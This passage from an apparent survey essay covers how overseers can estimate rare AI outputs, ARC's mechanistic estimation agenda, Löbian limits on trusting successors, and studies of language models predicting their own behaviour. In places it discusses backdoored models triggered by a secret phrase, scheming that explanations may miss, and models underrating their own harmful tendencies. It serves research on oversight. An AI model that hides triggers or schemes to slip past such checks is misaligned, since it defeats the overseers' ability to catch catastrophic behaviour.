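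The lemma also gives weak guarantees for small groups of questions. If only 5 per cent of questions are about medicine, the forecasts for them could be completely wrong and add only 0.05 to the average discrepancy. To keep the average forecast for this group within ten percentage points of the truth, the overseer would need e = 0.005, which makes 1/e² equal to 40,000. The overseer also has to see how the system does on a sample of questions to find out which corrections to make, and the guarantee applies only to questions from the same source.

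### Estimating very rare outputs

An AI system might produce a disastrous output once in a billion uses. If people used it ten billion times a day, this would happen about ten times a day. An overseer who tests the system on a million inputs will probably not see it.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton call this problem low-probability estimation: estimating how often a model's output will have some precisely defined property when the inputs come from a known source. With n random samples, an overseer can estimate probabilities well above 1/n. When the true probability is far below 1/n, the samples almost always contain no cases, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton studied a simple version in which the rare event is a language model picking one particular word or word fragment next. In a talk called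 *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that methods that use the model's internals beat plain sampling.

Another approach splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Suppose the first stage finds the tenth of inputs that bring the model closest to the rare output, and each later stage samples similar inputs to find the tenth that come closer still. Nine stages reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and each might need only about a thousand samples. But the method works only if some inputs bring the model partway to the rare output. If a model behaves normally until it receives an exact secret phrase, inputs that almost match the phrase may give no sign of what the full phrase does.

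### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often estimate quantities that they can neither calculate exactly nor sample adequately. Around one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one n in 191. But a large prime n is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to one in 127. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the larger primes bring it to about one in 145.

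Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, treat this as a general way of reasoning, in which one presumes that quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that they aren't, and then revises the estimate. Mathematicians and physicists already reasoned this way informally. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions one such argument for Fermat's last theorem and another that estimates how often certain patterns appear in Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton.

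They wanted a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a quantity and a list of such arguments and returns a best guess. They left open whether any estimator can use all the good arguments without being misled by spurious ones. Even valid arguments can mislead if they are presented selectively. For example, mentioning only the correction for odd numbers would leave the estimate at one in 95, which is much too high. This would be a serious weakness if the overseen system chose the arguments.

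The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use this kind of reasoning to estimate how often an AI model will do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. An overseer can estimate this from about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions are not actually independent, because a single hidden trigger makes all three true at once, the probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

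ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the model, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 30-bit inputs, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and 100 tested inputs all give an output of 1. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would raise its estimate only to 100/2³⁰, about one in ten million, because the tests cover only those 100 inputs. Such a small update seems perverse for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a system that may behave differently when tested.

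In 2025, ARC proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. The estimator takes as input the network's weights and a suitable explanation of their structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no person needs to understand it, because a program reads it.

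The best evidence so far comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. Its method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through the network. It calculates the averages, spreads and correlations of the values in each layer from those in the layer before, along with more detailed statistics that measure departures from a bell curve.

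For networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computing as 5,695 samples need, its typical error stayed below 30 per cent even for probabilities around one in 570,000. For events that rare, sampling with the same amount of computing is less accurate than guessing zero.

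ARC then set up a public contest to improve on these results. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best entries in the first phase, which used networks 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, with 1,024 units in each of 16 layers, to give mechanistic methods a better chance. A contestant known as 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* doing about 200 times better than sampling on these networks. So the advantage over sampling depends heavily on a network's shape, even when its weights are random.

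Trained networks are much harder to predict, because training builds structure into the weights that a method for random networks doesn't take into account. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. Looking only at the finished weights might not be enough, since most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code shows nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to find and use the structure that training builds in even one non-trivial example.

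David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises a further problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. An explanation of why a model does well in training may leave out any scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate), because the scheming doesn't help explain the performance. The explanation can't cover every detail that is irrelevant to performance, and he doesn't see what would make it include the scheming.

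Christiano believes that explanations of trained networks very likely exist. He gives a less than 50 per cent chance that people can find them without far more effort than training takes. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He writes that people currently have to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and count to learn how often it will solve a simple type of maths problem, because nobody can work this out from its internals.

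## Predicting and trusting oneself, one's equals and one's successors

Every system has at least one exact equal, which is itself. People often argue that a system can't contain a complete model of itself, because the model would have to contain a model of the model, and so on without end. For computer programs this is false, as a short English instruction shows:

Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

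Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quoted part. A program can write out its own text in the same way. It contains a quoted copy of most of that text and uses the copy twice, once as text and once as a quotation, so the copy doesn't need another copy inside it.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) generalizes this. If a program can do something with another program's text, such as measure its length or run it, then some program can do the same with its own text.

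Even with a full description of itself, a program can't simulate its whole run step by step and then use the result. If the run takes T steps, the simulation takes at least T and using the result takes at least one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1. The program may still be able to predict its output without simulating every step. For example, if its only output is a 0 printed by its last line, it may be able to work this out from its code long before it reaches that line.

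### Foreseeing one's own decisions

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine could completely predict its own future, even under classical physics. One difficulty is that the machine needs up-to-date information about its own state, and taking in that information changes the state. This is a serious problem for a machine meant to keep a complete record of its own memory, but less so for a program that works from its own text, which stays the same while the program reads it.

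In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, considered what happens when people hear predictions of their own choices. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of Anna's brain that she will accept a job. If Anna comes to believe this, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist started from, so the prediction may be wrong. The scientist might allow for this and find a prediction that will be correct if Anna believes it, much as Simon did for election forecasts. But its correctness depends on her believing it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that there is no prediction of her choice that she would be right to believe and wrong to doubt, although an observer who keeps quiet may predict her perfectly.

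The physicist Seth Lloyd turned such ideas into theorems about computation. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) models anyone or anything that answers yes-or-no questions as a program, called a decider. If a decider hasn't answered after T steps, Lloyd counts that as a no. He then uses the diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem to show that any method for predicting every decider's answers must sometimes take longer than the decider itself.

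Lloyd concludes that simulating your own decision-making is less efficient than just making the decision. He thinks this explains why people feel free even if physics determines their choices, since they can't know what they will decide until they have thought it through.

His theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish this for ordinary decisions. It rules out a fast method that works for every decider and every question, but not a quick, correct forecast of a particular choice. Lloyd himself provides a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time and then always order the chile rellenos. His wife knew exactly what he would order, and he could have known too by consulting his past orders instead of the menu. An AI system might also predict itself from its habits, but only experiments can show how well.

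### Equals who try to predict each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, each run starts another, and neither program ever chooses.

More computing power doesn't help, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) explain in *Reflective Oracles*. If both players were deterministic and predicted each other correctly, the first would always match the second and the second would always differ from the first, which is impossible. The paper quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

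Their solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", and the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Giving random answers lets an oracle remain correct about programs designed to contradict it. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. An oracle that always answered no would also be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random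 answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is a single oracle that follows the rules for all such programs.

They also show that players who use the oracle to find their best choice will play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. Each player can then know the other's probabilities exactly, but can't predict any single choice better than chance.

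No program can be a reflective oracle. For some of these oracles, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though in general nobody can tell when this has happened. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that all players must also share the same oracle, which is hard to justify. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. If one oracle leads both to keep left and another leads both to keep right, drivers who consult different oracles may crash.

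### Predicting an equal by proof

A program can sometimes predict another program without running it, by proving something about its source code. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

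*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies this game between programs that can read each other's text. Moshe Tennenholtz had shown in 2004 that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself, but adding even a comment to one copy makes both defect. Critch's program, FairBot, is less fragile. It searches all proofs of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and it defects if it finds none. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

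When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each program seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so it looks as though both searches will reach the limit and both programs will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either expected mutual defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

Both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from a version of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. If a formal system includes basic arithmetic and can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

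Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. The system can prove this from FairBot's text, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The theorem's proof has six steps:

1. Using the same trick that gives a program its own text, we write a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true".
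2. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove S, and by checking that proof it can also prove that S is provable. Together these give a proof of P.
3. So if S is provable, P is provable.
4. We assumed that if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to S, so we have now proved S.
6. S is therefore provable, and by step 4, P is true. The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it can prove P.

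Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but FairBot searches only proofs of up to k characters, so Critch's version keeps track of length. A single proof shows that FairBots cooperate for all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. Once k is large enough, this proof is much shorter than k characters, so both programs find it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had earlier found similar cooperation between idealised programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), but those programs could use proofs of any length and so couldn't run on a real computer.

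Critch's theorem also applies to two different programs with different limits on proof length, provided that each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and allows longer proofs when the other's code is longer. If both limits are above a certain threshold, a program with a basic limit of a million characters can correctly predict that one with a limit of a trillion will cooperate, though it could never simulate the other's search. So a weaker system can sometimes predict a stronger system's choice from the stronger system's design.

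This depends on the stronger program's choice being easy to prove from its code. A trained neural network has no line of code that makes it cooperate under a stated condition. Even FairBot can't feasibly try every possible proof, so a practical version would need a better way to find one that works.

A program that proves things about its own choices can also make bad choices. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

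Let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If P is provable, the program will find the proof and take the $5. P is then true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and logicians count an if-statement as true when its condition is false. The program can prove that P is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Given enough time, it finds a proof and takes the $5. Everything it proved is true, but it made the worse choice only because it found the proof. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that they rigged the example slightly by having the program take the $10 by default and the $5 if it finds a proof.

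### Approving a successor

An agent that designs a more capable successor can't predict in detail what the successor will do, for the same reason that a club player can't predict Stockfish's moves. It has to approve or reject the successor on general grounds. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015). People who build an AI system more capable than themselves are in a similar position to the agent.

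In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove. They wanted such agents to "tile", meaning that each would approve of a successor built on the same principles, so that the principles would repeat like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem prevents this in the simplest case, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle:

1. Agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system S, that the action is safe.
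2. A considers building agent B, which can search for proofs much faster but follows the same rule and uses the same system S.
3. A can't list B's future actions, so it has to prove a general statement, that every action B takes will be safe.
4. From B's design, A can prove that B takes an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
5. A must also prove that if S proves an action is safe, then the action really is safe, and it must prove this for every possible action.
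6. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this about an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. So S would have to prove that every possible action is safe, including the harmful ones.
7. If S proves only true statements, it can't do this. A therefore can't approve B, even though B's standards are the same as its own.

A could approve B if B used a weaker system that S can prove reliable. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes the general rule that an agent can formally trust only reasoning strictly weaker than its own. "Weaker" here refers to what the system's axioms can prove, so B could still be far faster and more skilled than A. But B's own successor would then need an even weaker system, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

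Despite the obstacle, an agent can still check proofs one at a time. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system. When the assistant reports a proof that some action is safe, the machine can't act on the report until it has checked every line of the proof, even though it already knows that the check will succeed. This is tedious, but usually much easier than finding the proof. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, similarly proposes that programs that modify themselves must provide a proof with every modification. An overseer who can check each proof doesn't need to trust the successor in general, but does need a precise definition of "safe" and proofs short enough to check.

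Fallenstein and Soares think real AI systems are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but they study proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. An overseer of today's AI models would already fail at step 4, because nobody can prove from a neural network's weights that the network takes only actions it has proved safe. The Löbian obstacle would remain even if someone solved that problem.

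### Partial repairs and their costs

One simple repair lets the machine act whenever it has proved that a proof of safety exists, even if it hasn't found that proof. Weaver shows that this isn't enough, because the machine might prove "either this action is safe, or it is provable that this action is safe" without being able to prove either half. Either half should justify the action, but the new rule doesn't permit it unless the machine can prove one of them.

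Weaver instead adds the idea of an assertible statement, roughly one with a perfect justification. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, so a machine allowed to act on assertible statements can act on its assistant's reports without checking them. In return, the system gives up the general rule that assertible statements are true, and the assumption that every statement either is or isn't assertible. Weaver proves that if the axioms of arithmetic it starts from are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, but his proof relies on reasoning from outside the system.

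Other repairs, including some in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, try to let agents approve successors without losing strength at each generation. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the strongest of these repairs lead to contradictions, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, an agent whose goal is that someone eventually presses a button can leave it unpressed if it can always prove that its successor will get it pressed. Every later agent can do the same, so the button may never be pressed.

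*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* lists two schemes that avoid both problems. In one, parametric polymorphism, statements can contain an unspecified number κ. An agent that learns its successor has proved a statement may conclude only a slightly weaker one, with κ − 1 in place of κ. Even with these schemes, trusting other reasoners in the agent's environment, such as Weaver's assistant, remains a concern.

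*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) removes an assumption that Löb's theorem needs. Step 2 of the theorem's proof relies on the rule that if a system can prove something, it can also prove that it can prove it. Standard logics of knowledge have a similar rule, that people who know something also know that they know it. These logics also assume that whatever people know is true. Ahrenbach shows that if such a logic allows self-referential sentences, it implies that people know every statement, including contradictions.

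In Ahrenbach's two Löb-safe logics, whatever an agent knows is still true, but the agent no longer always knows that it knows it. In one of them, an agent can believe a statement only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows the statement. This blocks the proof of Löb's theorem but doesn't show how an agent could approve a successor. Ahrenbach also leaves open whether agents with these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

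Probabilistic reasoning offers another way around the obstacle, because Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to it, as Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013. Logical inductors, the markets in mathematical claims that Garrabrant and colleagues designed, come to trust their own future prices. Such a market values a claim today at about 80 cents or more on the assumption that its price next year will be above 80 cents, even though it doesn't yet know that price. The market gives up certainty. Its self-trust is guaranteed only in the long run and covers only its own later beliefs, not the actions of a separate successor.

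*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) extends the probabilistic approach to actions. It examines when an agent that chooses whatever it expects to have the best results would see no advantage in modifying itself. The simplest theorem is about an agent that decides in advance how to respond to every possible situation. This agent doesn't need to trust its later self, because that self has no decisions left to make.

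In a more realistic theorem, the agent makes each choice when the situation arises. Beforehand it knows the rule its later self will follow, but not what that self will choose. Each self-modification must change only one later choice, and the agent's separate choices must fit together well. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects a later choice to be at least as good as it would expect if it could already work out the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that this assumption comes close to assuming the foresight they wanted to do without.

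## How well language models predict their own behaviour

Developers would save a lot of work if they could ask a language model how it would behave and trust the answer. Such an answer is a self-prediction, a system's forecast of its own behaviour in a situation it is not yet in. Lloyd's theorem does not rule out a model whose self-predictions are usually right, so researchers have to measure how often real models predict themselves correctly.

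A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without any special knowledge of itself. For example, almost any chatbot could correctly predict that it would answer "What is the capital of France?" with a word starting with P, and could predict the same of other chatbots. Privileged access is information a system has about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour.

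In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) add the condition that an introspecting system's method must be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less. They imagine a patient who wakes up and correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer that someone has just used on them. This fails the condition because anyone else could have read the thermometer. They then tested four models on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models given the same text judged the setting at least as accurately.

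According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and internal states that represent other internal states, such as one that represents "I guessed that answer". A model that predicts the second letter of its answer by privately working out the answer and reading off the letter has privileged access, but it needn't represent anything about its own states. An overseer who only wants accurate forecasts doesn't need the model to introspect in this sense. Privileged access matters more, because without it the overseer could get equally good forecasts from another model.

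### Training models to predict themselves

Much of the current debate began with experiments by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their response would be if someone asked them to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers checked each answer by giving the model the original prompt in a separate conversation. They asked for a property of the response because a model could produce the response itself by ignoring the hypothetical wording. They also asked whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

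Before training, the models' predictions of their own behaviour were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of prompts it hadn't seen. The accuracy of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

The examples alone might have explained this improvement, so the researchers also trained models on each other's behaviour. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, the more capable model, trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour but predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly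 only 36.6 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4o predicted itself.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so it hadn't simply memorised facts about itself.

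Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model might work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This would also explain some of the failures, since a single pass through the network can work out one word but not a whole film review. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. Training also didn't consistently improve their performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training tasks, or on tasks that required a model to coordinate with copies of itself.

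The advantage a model has in predicting its own behaviour disappeared on one task that matters more for oversight. Llama and GPT-4o had to predict whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Similarity and other explanations

A model could predict its own behaviour better than other models can because it resembles itself most, even without any access to its own states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with 21 open models, including some pairs that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

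The researchers gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and compared how much more probability a model assigned to one sentence than the other with which sentence it preferred when asked. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, but they did not. The correlation between the two measurements never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, and similarity between models explained any closer match to a model's own probabilities. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

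Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger models or other settings might show introspection. They also didn't train the models to predict themselves. But their point about similarity applies to Binder and colleagues' main experiment. If Llama answers questions about itself by working out what it would say, and GPT-4o answers questions about Llama partly by working out what GPT-4o would say, then each model will be best at predicting itself, but a near-twin of Llama might predict Llama equally well. Training such a near-twin on Llama's behaviour would test this directly, but neither study did so.

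*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without special training, models predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models did, by a margin that would arise by chance only about one time in 50. The tasks included predicting one of the first ten words of a response and predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would take after reasoning about it. When GPT-5.2 was asked to predict immediately what it would decide after reasoning, its predictions were also closer to its eventual decisions than its snap decisions were. However, the other models hadn't been trained on the behaviour they were predicting, so they were less well informed than the model predicting itself, and the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were to each other.

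Some researchers have asked models about their activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes text) rather than their responses. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing labelled examples, the model could often identify a new sentence's group. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could do this at least as well using only the input words. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

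They found the same problem in an experiment on conflicting beliefs. A prompt might assert that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to choose one of three labels for how strongly its stored knowledge of Paris had competed with this claim. Llama was right 46 per cent of the time on one version and Google's Gemma model 48 per cent. Classifiers given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 and 57 per cent.

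Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by altering the activations of Claude models, adding a pattern that represents a concept. The prompt contained no clue, but the models could sometimes tell that something had changed. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish it from the effects of the prompt. They seem to detect that something is unusual without being able to tell what caused it.

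These results don't undermine Binder and colleagues' experiment, which Singh and colleagues accept as evidence of privileged access but not of strong introspection.

### Foreseeing the effect of a change

An overseer often needs to know why a model gave an answer and what would have changed it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake Gemma made about the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names caused the mistake, which Gemma made only once in 30 attempts when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

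Karvonen and colleagues used an automated system to find thousands of such cases, then trained models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. To test for privileged access, they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and on data about each other. Both models predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, and the same was true of Llama's.

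In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested models on nine types of question about their own behaviour. They scored each model by how much better it predicted than a simple rule based only on overall frequencies. For instance, a model that changes its answer after 5 per cent of edits can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting no change, which shows no skill. Current models had some skill but were far from perfect, and more capable models weren't consistently better.

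Language models sometimes fail to predict that a change to a prompt will change their behaviour. A short misleading statement changed the answer to a school-level maths problem from 623 to 622 in nine of GPT-5.5's ten attempts and all ten of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Both models had predicted that it would make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 used a loop in two of five programs it wrote to find the largest number in a list. When the prompt also asked for variables with names like "for_" and "while_", it used a loop in all five, though it had predicted no change.

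Zeng and colleagues improved these scores with training that rewarded accurate predictions, but they did not find that a model consistently predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. After training, a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. They found an advantage for self-prediction on only one task, when comparing Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

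### Tendencies and sources of disagreement

A model's general tendencies matter more than any single response when people decide where to use it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether 12 models could predict their own tendencies, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as discrimination and lying under pressure. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, separately for each academic subject. The model then had to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and actual rates would mean that the model had perfectly predicted how its behaviour varied between subjects, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it had not predicted this variation at all.

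When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. A model's predictions also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). So the models were mostly describing how AI assistants behave in general. Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this, since on some evaluations most of the measurable variation was specific to each model.

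When models saw only a description, they consistently estimated lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points. Larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, although the data can't rule out a small one.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Donald MacKay had raised a similar difficulty about people who hear predictions of their own choices. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a property of one response because its network computes that property while producing the response, but can't report a rate across many situations in the same way because no single pass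 through the network represents it.

Models can also fail to foresee what a single decision will depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a question on which several runs of a model disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. In the main test, a small OpenAI model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times. The same model read all the scouting reports used for the forecasts and named the cruxes it expected. For one game, it named whether free throws would be decisive, but one actual crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

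The researchers took up to 25 predicted and 25 actual cruxes for each game and grouped those with the same meaning. On average, 13.4 per cent of groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. If the two sets had been random samples from the same pool, the figure would have been 39.2 per cent. The model's predictions therefore differed systematically from what its forecasts disagreed about, though this doesn't mean it did worse than someone guessing blindly. Models predicted the cruxes of their own forecasts at most marginally better than those of another model's forecasts. Most of the models were small, and the size of the gap varied with the models used and, in a second set of forecasts, from one draw of predictions to the next.

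### Explanations that help others predict

The most encouraging results come from models' explanations of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics.

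In a typical case, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The second question, called a counterfactual, describes a patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. Five other models predict the first model's answer for the second patient, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues then calculate the normalised simulatability gain:

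gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it. They have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the normalised gain is 30 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they made predictions less accurate.

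Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent and raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, explanations gave no detectable help or made predictions worse. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

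Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, knowing the model's most likely answer to every question would have given an observer a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent from its explanations.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Normalised gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with the models' own explanations than with the substitutes, depending on the family. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9 per cent with its own explanations and 31.7 per cent with substitutes. So about nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another family's model could supply from the question and answer alone. Since the substitutes always came from other families, the small remaining advantage could reflect similarity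 between models in the same family.

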